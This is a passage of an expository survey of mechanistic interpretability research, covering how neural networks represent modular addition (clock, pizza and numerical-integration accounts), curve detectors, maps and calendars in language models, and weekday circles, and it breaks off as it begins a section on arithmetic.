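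The trained network represented each number by its sine and cosine at five frequencies. Trigonometric identities turn these into the sine and cosine of the sum, for example

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the logits had approximately the form

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_k \alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where αₖ is the strength of frequency k. Every wave in this sum peaks at the correct answer. One wave alone might barely single it out: with p = 59 and k = 1, the wave is only 0.6 percent lower at the neighboring answers. But waves of several frequencies all peak together only at the correct answer, so their sum is clearly highest there. The formula accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

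### The pizza algorithm

The identity above requires products of a's coordinates with b's. Attention can compute them because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They also found a different procedure in networks with constant attention, where the MLP layer receives only an average of the two points on the circle.

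The average of points at the angles wa and wb lies on the line through the center at the angle w(a + b)/2. Its distance from the center is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and this distance scales the logits:

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_k \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The pizza algorithm is named for the regions that belong to each answer, which look like pairs of opposite pizza slices. It has difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their average lies at the center, where all the slices meet. Using several circles with different frequencies helps, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a trained network's embeddings (its starting vectors for the numbers), the network answered 32.8 percent of pairs correctly. With three circles, it answered 91.4 percent correctly.

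Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm changed quite abruptly from the pizza to the clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which they left for future research to analyze.

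Neither formula explains what happens inside the MLP layer. In a pizza network, the layer has to double the angle w(a + b)/2 to get w(a + b). Nanda and colleagues had shown that certain weighted sums of neurons approximate the sine and cosine of w(a + b), but not how the neurons produce them. Zhong and colleagues pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, but the networks used messier combinations. For one circle in one network, Zhong and colleagues listed the weights of 44 neurons, computed the neurons' weighted sum at each angle, and saw that it followed a cosine of the doubled angle. This confirms that the neurons double the angle, but it leaves open why those particular weights work.

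### An integral over phases

Yip and colleagues explained the doubling in networks with constant attention, p = 59 and 512 neurons. Four frequencies dominate their main network: 12, 18, 21 and 22. Each neuron's main frequency appears in both its input and its output weights. If a neuron's input phase is φ, its input is, up to a constant factor,

$$\tfrac12\cos(wa+\phi)+\tfrac12\cos(wb+\phi)=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos(s+\phi),\qquad s=\frac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

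Each neuron's output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + ψ), where ψ is the neuron's output phase. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, with an R² (the share of variance that a fit explains) above 0.99. The input phases are spaced roughly evenly around the circle.

The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is the same for all neurons of one frequency, so it can wait. What remains is a sum of terms of the form ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ), one for each neuron. If many phases cover the circle evenly, this sum approximates an integral over a full turn:

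$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi)]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

To derive this, let θ = s + φ and d = w(a + b − c). Since 2s = w(a + b), the second cosine becomes cos(2θ − d), which equals cos 2θ cos d + sin 2θ sin d. An integral over a full turn has the same value wherever the turn starts, so θ can also run from −π to π. The sine term contributes nothing, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. ReLU also removes the half-turn where cos θ is negative. This leaves cos d multiplied by

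$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos2\theta\,d\theta=\tfrac12\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}(\cos\theta+\cos3\theta)\,d\theta=\tfrac12\left(2-\tfrac23\right)=\tfrac23$$

Restoring the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) scales the result. If the factor is negative, it also reverses the sign of cos(s + φ), which is equivalent to adding half a turn to s. This sign change has no effect because the result depends only on 2s, so the scale is the absolute value |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which gives the pizza formula.

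Each neuron therefore corresponds to one rectangle under the curve of the integrand. The rectangle's height is the integrand's value at the neuron's phase, and its width depends on the size of the neuron's weights. The layer approximates the integral by adding up these rectangles, which makes it a quadrature rule.

Suppose that eight neurons have the phases 0, 45, 90 and so on up to 315 degrees, and that w(a + b) is 60 degrees, so s is 30 degrees. Four of the neurons fire. For the correct answer, wc is also 60 degrees:

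| Phase φ | Activation | Output weight cos(60° + 2φ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.866 | 0.5 | 0.433 |
| 45° | 0.259 | −0.866 | −0.224 |
| 270° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 315° | 0.966 | 0.866 | 0.837 |
| Sum | | | 0.795 |

Multiplying the sum by the width of each rectangle, 2π/8, gives the correct answer a score of 0.625, compared with 0.667 for the integral. A candidate a quarter turn away gets 0.03, compared with an integral of zero, and one half a turn away gets −0.625. Two of the four active neurons lower the correct answer's score, so looking at any one active neuron would reveal little about the result. With sixteen neurons, the correct answer gets 0.658.

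The size of these errors follows from writing the neuron's response as a sum of waves:

$$\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta)=\frac1\pi+\frac12\cos\theta+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos2\theta-\frac{2}{15\pi}\cos4\theta+\frac{2}{35\pi}\cos6\theta-\dots$$

Only the cos 2θ term should affect the output. Multiplying a term cos nθ by the output weight produces two waves in φ, one with n − 2 cycles per turn and one with n + 2. Summing over N evenly spaced phases cancels every wave except those whose number of cycles is a multiple of N. With eight neurons, the largest unwanted term that survives is cos 6θ, because 6 + 2 = 8. Its coefficient is 3/35 of the cos 2θ coefficient, or 8.6 percent. With sixteen neurons, the largest is cos 14θ, and the ratio falls to 3/195, or 1.5 percent. Building |cos t| − |sin t| from ReLU neurons, once for the cosine of the doubled angle and once for the sine, gives the same eight-neuron layer,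 so the approximation that Zhong and colleagues noticed is a coarse version of the same integral.

### Measuring an explanation by the cost of a proof

Yip and colleagues judge an explanation by a standard that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The method turns the explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The proof has to assume the worst case for every part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, so a good explanation gives a high minimum with little calculation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) credits the method with testing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

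Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers without MLP layers that pick the largest of four numbers. Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92 percent. A proof that treated the network's separate paths one at a time took about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95.3 percent. Proofs with about 2²¹ operations guaranteed roughly 70 percent at best. Shorter proofs guarantee much less because small unexplained errors in different parts of the network might all add up in the same direction, and the bound must cover that case even if it never happens.

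Yip and colleagues applied this standard to the integral. They split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The first half contributes nothing to the integral at a neuron's main frequency, so they bounded the error of the second. The curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits how far the curve can rise or fall across a rectangle's width. Adding up these worst cases, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled, takes one pass over the neurons and covers all 3,481 input pairs at once.

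The resulting bounds on the relative error were 0.48, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.70 for the four frequencies, where 1 is the error from predicting zero everywhere. Yip and colleagues also tried every case and found that the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. The integral therefore explains enough of the layer to rule out large errors with little computation, but the proof does not account for most of the layer's accuracy. They suspect that places where the rectangles are crowded partly cancel nearby places where they are sparse, but know of no quick way to calculate this effect.

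Some of the gap between the proven bound and the true error comes from the crudeness of the method. About 116 neurons have frequency 12. If their phases were spaced perfectly evenly, the true error would be below 0.001, but the method would still give a bound of only about 0.1.

The real phases are only slightly more evenly spaced than random ones. The spacing between neighbors averages 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, while random phases would have a standard deviation about equal to the average spacing. But 116 random phases with equal weights would typically give an error of about 30 percent, several times the observed error, so training must have balanced the group without spacing the phases evenly. The wave expansion suggests how, because the largest errors disappear when the weighted averages of the sines and cosines of 2φ and 4φ are zero, which doesn't require even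 spacing. A proof that checked those averages directly might close much of the gap.

The bounds also leave out the layer's biases, the path that bypasses the layer, and several smaller terms, so they limit the error of the integration but don't guarantee that the network answers correctly.

### Results across 151 networks

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with the same architecture, long enough for them to answer every pair correctly. Each used a different random seed, which set the initial weights and the choice of training pairs. In 100 of the networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, ignoring neurons whose largest component was a constant. In 27 more, fewer than ten neurons broke this pattern, and in the other 24, ten or more did.

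Yip and colleagues ran the later tests only on the 100 networks with matching frequencies. In 78 of these, the doubling of phases held with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. In 54, the average gap between phases was larger than the standard deviation of the gaps, which they take as a sign of roughly even spacing. This test is weak, because random phases would pass it about half the time.

The results for the integral were better. The 100 networks contained 358 groups of neurons, each with one frequency, and the errors stayed below 0.1 in 82 percent of them. For these groups, the median bound was 47 percent of the trivial one. A layer can evidently approximate the integral well without passing the test for even phases. Yip and colleagues conclude that most of the trained networks perform numerical integration. This is fair, but the 51 networks they left out of the error calculations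 also learned the task, and some of them may do it in another way.

### Secondary frequencies

Although the main network has constant attention, the pizza formula fits its logits with an R² of only 0.86, while the clock formula reaches 0.98. Yip and colleagues traced this result to a smaller wave in each neuron's input. Its frequency is almost always twice the main frequency, and its phase is twice the main phase plus half a turn. For example, neurons with a main frequency of 12 have a secondary frequency of 24.

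The x/2 half of ReLU, which contributes nothing at the main frequency, passes this smaller wave on. The wave has the same doubled phase as the output weights, so it doesn't cancel when one sums over the neurons. If its relative size is β, it adds

$$-\frac{\pi}{2}\,\beta\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

to the logits. When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the term favors the correct answer exactly where the pizza fails. When a and b are equal, it works against the correct answer, but there the pizza signal is at its strongest. If the extra term has at most 0.4 times the strength of the main one, the combined signal varies between 0.4 and about 0.71, while the pizza signal alone varies between 0 and 1. This is much closer to the constant strength of the clock.

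As a check, Yip and colleagues looked only at the part of the logits that comes from |x|/2. The order reversed for that part, with the pizza fitting better (R² = 0.99) than the clock (R² = 0.85).

Zhong and colleagues had already found the same term in the embeddings. Their pizzas came with "accompanying pizzas," circles with twice the frequency, whose contribution to the logits has this formula. For their main evidence for the pizza, they kept one circle at a time, which removes the circle with the doubled frequency. The pizza formula then explained 99 percent of the variance. Removing the accompanying circles from the whole network lowered its accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 percent. The secondary frequencies change few answers, but they change the logits enough to make one algorithm look like the other. Yip and colleagues found secondary frequencies in about 84 percent of the neurons in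 their other networks.

### Why a few frequencies are enough

In 2023, Depen Morwani and colleagues gave an early explanation of why training favors waves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that they proved a solution whose neurons cover every frequency maximizes the margin, which is the lead of the correct logit over the others when the weights have a limited size. But the proof uses an unusual measure of weight size, and most of the transformers that Yip and colleagues trained had only three to five key frequencies out of 29.

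McCracken and colleagues showed that a few frequencies are enough to single out the correct answer. A wrong answer can lie near the peak of one wave, but it is unlikely to lie near the peaks of several waves with random frequencies. By their theorem, when p = 59, five random frequencies are enough for a 90 percent chance that the correct answer leads by at least a tenth of its own score. For a modulus ten times as large, seven are enough. In their experiments, the number of frequencies also grew with the logarithm of the modulus if the network had trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer. Networks with neither learned all the frequencies, and the researchers say they don't know why.

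They regard the clock and the pizza as two versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 together determine any number below 91. Similarly, a neuron fires for numbers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and neurons with different frequencies together narrow down the answer. In networks made only of MLP layers, up to four deep, replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved perfect accuracy. This description covers more architectures than the integral does because it leaves out how the weights perform the calculation.

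### How the phases arise in training

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how the doubled and spread-out phases arise. The network has 512 ReLU neurons and no attention, and was trained on all input pairs for p = 23. Each neuron again learned one frequency, with an output phase twice its input phase, and the neurons together covered all 11 frequencies.

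They then replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with |x| or x², but fell to about 4 percent, no better than guessing, with x or x³. The integral explains this. When the phases cover the circle evenly, the layer keeps only the cos 2θ component of each neuron's response to cos θ. Squaring cos θ produces this component, since cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2, but odd functions like x³ do not.

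Squaring also shows the weakness of the pizza algorithm. Its scale becomes cos²(w(a − b)/2), and summing over all frequencies gives a peak at a + b and two false peaks at 2a and 2b. He and colleagues show that the false peaks are normally half as high as the true one, so the network still answers correctly.

Their theory of training uses squaring neurons and very small initial weights. Any set of initial weights is a mixture of waves of all frequencies. For one neuron and one frequency, let α and β be the sizes of the input and output waves, and let D = 2φ − ψ measure how far the output phase is from twice the input phase. Early in training, their rates of change are

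$$\dot\alpha\approx2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \dot\beta\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \dot D\approx-p\left(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

If α and β start equal, the bracket in the last equation stays positive and D moves toward zero, which produces the doubled phase. Once D is small, both waves grow, and they grow faster as they get larger. The frequencies don't affect one another at this stage, so one that starts large and well aligned soon outgrows the rest, and the neuron ends up with a single frequency.

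The neurons don't affect one another at this stage either. He et al. prove that in an infinitely wide network with random initial phases, the final input phases are uniformly distributed. This spread therefore comes from the random initial weights and requires no coordination between neurons. The result agrees with the nearly random gaps that Yip et al. measured, but it doesn't explain why their networks integrate so much more accurately than random phases would. The extra accuracy probably develops later, when the neurons jointly reduce the remaining errors, a stage the theory doesn't cover.

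To study grokking, He and colleagues also trained networks on three quarters of the pairs. Each neuron first learns a mixture of waves that fits the training pairs but not the others. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero, then removes the weaker waves, and accuracy on the unseen pairs rises. Nanda and colleagues had described a similar sequence in their transformer, where the circular mechanism was in place before the sudden improvement.

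Chance matters less when some frequencies are stronger in the input. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a network of squaring neurons received numbers encoded with three frequencies of unequal strength. It learned the frequencies one at a time, beginning with the strongest.

### The limits of a symmetric task

Much of the neatness of these results comes from the task. Adding 1 to *a* moves the answer by 1, whatever *a* is, and waves are the natural components of anything with this symmetry. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. Finding the same waves in such a different network is stronger evidence about modular addition than about how networks calculate in general.

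Researchers also knew which waves to look for in modular addition. Modular multiplication was harder because networks that had learned it seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong kind of Fourier analysis. With a modulus of 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. An analysis that orders the numbers by exponent finds only a few waves in the network's embeddings, and its neurons fall into groups with one frequency each. For most quantities in a language model, nobody knows in advance what the right ordering would be, or whether there is one.

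A symmetric task can also leave a representation partly undetermined. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) trained a single transformer on modular addition in two artificial languages that share no tokens. The model represented answers in both languages in nearly the same subspace, but the vectors for the same number in the two languages were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015. With p = 113, there are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers that keep every sum correct, so addition alone doesn't determine which number is which. When the model also had to pick the larger of two numbers, only one labeling remained possible, and the similarity rose to 0.843. Numbers in ordinary text have an order and many other relations, so a network that has learned only to add is a poor guide to how a language model arranges them.

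Yip and colleagues' method also depends on conditions that are easier to meet in a small network. It needs a single variable, here the phase, that orders the neurons in a group so that their contributions change smoothly from one to the next. In a language model, the same neuron may take part in many unrelated computations. Yip and colleagues also learned that the real errors were about a tenth of their bounds only by testing every input, which is impossible for a language model. Language models do contain Fourier features, but this alone doesn't show that their MLP layers compute this integral. Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labor-intensive and think it will need automated tools before it is practical for other networks.

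## Observed geometry: edges, places and dates inside trained networks

A network trained on photographs or ordinary text has a much less clearly defined task than modular addition. Researchers usually begin by recording activations as some quantity in the input varies, such as the angle of a curve, the latitude of a city or the day of the week, and looking for a pattern. Some studies also alter the pattern to see whether the network's output changes.

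### Curve detectors in an image classifier

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten curve-detecting neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories. Each neuron fires most for curves facing a particular way and less as the curve turns away from that orientation. When the researchers rotated images and plotted all ten responses together, they saw a row of overlapping bumps, with one neuron starting to fire as its neighbor's response faded.

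This is a population code for orientation, much like the code for reaching direction in motor cortex. Unlike the neurons in the modular-addition networks, each neuron here also has a clear meaning by itself, "a curve facing roughly this way."

To test that meaning, the researchers drew artificial curves of many orientations and radii. The most effective curves raised a neuron's response up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and color made little difference. One of the researchers also labeled more than 800 image patches by hand for a single neuron. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of that neuron's total activity. Much of the rest may be labeling error, since some patches he had marked as unrelated contained faint curves. Barely visible changes to an artificial curve could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations, so the code is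 less smooth than the bumps suggest.

The ten neurons also leave gaps, two of them large. Neurons that respond to two different orientations partly fill these gaps. Sparse autoencoders trained on the network's early layers have since revealed more curve detectors in them.

Some of the evidence from Cammarata and colleagues is causal, as they say, but it concerns what makes the neurons fire and doesn't show what later layers do with the ten activations. For instance, they adjusted an image step by step to excite a neuron as much as possible, and always got curves. A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), turned to the earlier layers and worked out from the weights how the network builds curve detectors out of detectors for lines and edges. The researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and its neurons responded to artificial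 curves approximately as the originals do. Few studies of a continuous code in a large network have explained so fully how the network produces it.

The rippled loop that theory predicts for a tightly packed circular quantity also appears among InceptionV1's curve-detector features. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Chris Olah had predicted such ripples, and Gorton observed them in 2024.

Vision research has since moved from single neurons to surfaces and subspaces. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists image models that represent colors on smooth surfaces organized by hue, saturation and lightness, and others whose activations mirror the spatial arrangement of objects. Fel, Kowal and Byun split the activations of vision models into subspaces of several dimensions and concluded that most concepts in those models need more than one dimension.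 The curve detectors now look like an unusually easy case, in which individual neurons happened to line up with the quantity being represented.

### Maps and calendars in Llama

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the Llama 2 language models represent locations and dates. They ran the names of places, people, artworks and news stories through each model and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for the places and a date for the rest. The table gives results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters.

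| Names | Number | R² of linear probe | Error | Error with region or period held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, movies and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
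| *New York Times* headlines, by date | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error is the fraction of other names that the probe places closer to the correct point than it places the correct name, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Larger models did better. A nonlinear probe with 256 neurons improved the scores only slightly, and it did worse for New York City.

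A probe can score well even if the model has no map. If the model had only a yes-or-no feature for each country, a latitude probe could give the feature for France a weight of 46 degrees, placing both Paris and Marseille at 46. Such a probe would score well across the world, but all its geography would come from the researchers' labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection and tested it by leaving whole countries, states or centuries out of the probe's training data. If the model had only country features, a probe trained without French places would have learned no weight for the France feature. As the last column shows, the errors for places grew but mostly stayed well below those from guessing. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the rest but at the wrong distance. The researchers call this weak evidence for a real map, because broader features, such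 as one for a continent, could produce the same result. For dates, leaving out a whole century of historical figures barely changed the error, which is hard to explain with a separate feature for each century.

A model might not use even a real map, since word statistics alone can produce a rough one, as earlier studies had found for a few hundred well-known cities. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore searched for single neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found several, including one in the 7-billion-parameter model whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the model prompts saying that a certain song, movie or book "was written in 19" and held this neuron at a series of fixed values. The model's predicted decade changed in all three cases.

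They also set individual neurons to zero and recorded which words became hardest to predict. For one space neuron, many of these were codes for types of climate. For another, the word was often "Europe," as in a sentence about one of the continent's oldest cities. The lists contain only the ten most affected passages for each neuron, so they show where a neuron matters but not how much overall.

The experiments make it likely that the model uses some of the information the probes read, but they do not show that it uses this information as a map, for example by comparing two positions to judge a distance. A neuron that favors "198" over "196" as the start of a year could work equally well if the model represented dates only loosely as "older" or "newer." Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the underlying code is a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place stored as a mixture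 of the nearest points. The map would then be a tiling, like the curve detectors, and the straight axes of latitude and longitude would come from the probe.

### Circles of weekdays and months

A latitude probe fits one direction at a time. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, wanted to find features that no single direction could represent, so they needed a test to distinguish a multidimensional feature from a set of simpler ones.

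In their definition, a feature assigns each relevant input a point in a space with some number of dimensions. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift the axes so that the coordinates split into two groups, *a* and *b*, in either of two ways:

- *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example, if knowing one did not help to predict the other.
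- The points are a mixture of separate sets, one of which has fewer dimensions. Dog breeds would be an example if each breed had an axis of its own, since only one would be active at a time.

A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, and if the horizontal coordinate is 0, the vertical one must be 1 or −1. The two coordinates therefore depend on each other, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. A straight line contains at most two of the points, so no sizable part of the circle fits in fewer dimensions.

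Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores to measure how close they come. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other at any rotation. The second is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line. They grouped sparse autoencoder directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the results. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked among the top 28, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Few other high-ranking groups had an obvious meaning, and the researchers do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

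To test whether models use the circles, researchers wrote 49 problems like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the weekday problems and 143 of the month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would. GPT-2 also has the circles, so a model can store the days in a circle without being able to solve these problems.

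In the two models that could do the task, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activations at the weekday's token to a circle. They then replaced the point for one day with the point for another, for example Monday with Thursday, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so the only information left about the day at that token and layer was its place on the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. The effect faded at about layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt. When they substituted points from across the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

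To test whether the fitted circle was an artifact of the labels, the researchers repeated the experiment with the plane from the sparse autoencoder, which had received no labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, this put the intended answer ahead of the original one by an average of 2.01 logits, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted with labels. When they used each layer-8 plane at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the fitted one had no effect.

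This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the later computation takes the day from this plane. The experiment does not quite establish Engels and colleagues' further claim that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Any correct method must use the day named in the prompt, so changing the day would change the answer whether the model then adds by rotating the circle or in some other way.

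### Seven points or a ring

Weekdays are also a poor example of a continuous quantity, because there are only seven of them and one can always draw a smooth curve through seven points. The calendar order is a real finding, since there are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, but it doesn't show that the positions between Monday and Tuesday mean anything. If those positions mean nothing, the circle is a set of seven separate states, and calling it analog would be misleading.

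Engels and colleagues found some evidence for continuity. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation toward Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, retested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences that combined seven days and 22 clock times. They saw the same shifts, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle tracked time continuously through the week, 11 p.m. would be about 24 degrees from noon on the same day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy," moved the activation about as far as phrases about time did.

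The model did not use the shifts either. When the researchers moved the activation halfway to the next day along the circle, in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around," the predicted time changed by about a minute at most. They also took a direction outside the circle's plane from the difference between late and early times. Moving the activation the same distance in that direction changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle's plane.

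Points between two days don't seem to represent doubt about which day it is. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," shifting the balance between the days moved the activation toward the center, near the spoke for one of the two days, rather than along the arc. At an even split, its distance from the center was 21 to 27 percent smaller than when the day was certain.

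Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effects changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays, so the response looked like a staircase with seven steps. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found a smooth response on the same prompts, but they had intervened at layer 28, close to the output. A smooth response near the end of a network may mean only that the last few layers turn small changes in activation into small changes in probability.

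Ordinary text did not fill the gaps either. In nearly 33,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations for any one day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this spread came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. To remove that shift, the researchers put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the excerpt's average. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters.

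The staircase is the least secure of these results. It relies on earlier findings that networks respond weakly to small changes around their normal activations, and nobody fully understands why. Part of the effect also came from the output scores of the weekday names themselves, although a weaker version remained without them. The time-of-day experiment does not depend on any of this, and it most directly contradicts the interpretation of the circle as continuous.

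Researchers don't yet know whether the same holds for continuous quantities. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted Llama 3.1 8B's activations for ages, temperatures and colors and found smooth curves and surfaces. Colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, the model's descriptions of a temperature and its names for colors also changed gradually. Temperatures and colors have intermediate values, so they are a more natural place to look for a continuous code than days of the week. But the weekday experiments show that a gradual change in output is not enough to establish such a code. A stronger test would check whether inputs with intermediate values produce activations on the part of the curve or surface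 between neighboring values, and whether early interventions there have intermediate effects.

### Place cells, grid cells and networks that navigate

Neuroscientists have studied continuous codes for position far longer. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described place cells, which are cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. In 2005, Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in a neighboring region. Each grid cell fires at many locations that form a regular triangular lattice. The firing of one grid cell doesn't distinguish between these locations, but cells with different spacings can together narrow down the position, much as several frequencies together single out the answer in modular addition.

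Gurnee and colleagues compare the features that track line length in a language model to place cells and curve detectors, because in all three cases each unit covers one range of a continuous variable. The features for longer lines cover wider ranges, a pattern common in how animals perceive numbers. The comparison is only about how the variable is represented, and a language model and a hippocampus may compute position differently.

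Two groups reported a closer parallel in 2018. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks, which carry their activity from one time step to the next, to track position from speed and direction alone. Some units developed regular, grid-like firing patterns, and others fired near the borders. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the activity of simulated place cells during movement, and about a quarter of the units in one layer became grid-like. An agent that received this layer's output learned to navigate to goals and take shortcuts. Many readers took these results to mean that grid cells are a natural solution to tracking position.

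Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete objected in 2022 that the grid-like units came from the researchers' choices rather than from the task of tracking position. They trained thousands of networks with different settings and found that most learned the task, but only a small fraction developed grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended on choices such as the exact form of the simulated place cells that the network had to predict.

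Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that an existing theory had already explained when grid-like units should appear. It predicts them when, and only when, the training targets have certain spatial statistics and the units' activity cannot be negative, and they argued that the new simulations fit this prediction. The two sides disagree about how natural these conditions are. On both accounts, a network can learn to track position without developing grid-like units, so finding them in a trained network does not show that the task required them.

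### One shape, several operations

Recordings can show that a network represents a quantity and what shape the representation has, but not which operation acts on it. The clock and the pizza, for example, both start from numbers on circles but operate on them differently. Recordings from the weekday problems don't settle the method either. To find the day four days after Friday, a model could rotate Friday's point by four sevenths of a turn or look up the pair in a memorized table of 49 answers. It could also treat Friday as 5, add 4 to get 9, and subtract 7 to reach 2, which is Tuesday.

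All three methods could start from the same seven points, and all three would be consistent with the result when Engels and colleagues swapped one day for another, but they differ in the steps that follow. Rotation requires the model to turn "four" into an angle. The third method requires it to represent 9 at some stage, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. A lookup table needs neither the angle nor the 9. The difference matters in practice because a 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that Llama does not add months on its month circle.

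## Interventions on arithmetic in language models

A language model usually answers a small addition problem such as "36+59=" in one step, by producing the token 95. To do this, it has to combine two numbers stored at different token positions. Some researchers think models represent numbers as waves and combine the waves. Others think models apply many simple rules, or look up the last digit of the answer while estimating its size separately. All of these proposals rest partly on experiments that change activations or switch off neurons. Such experiments give evidence about what the model uses in its computation, as well as what it stores.

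### Numbers on a helix

In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found Fourier features in a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on addition. Its MLP layers mainly used low-frequency features to approximate the size of the answer, and its attention layers mainly used high-frequency features to compute remainders, such as whether the answer is even.

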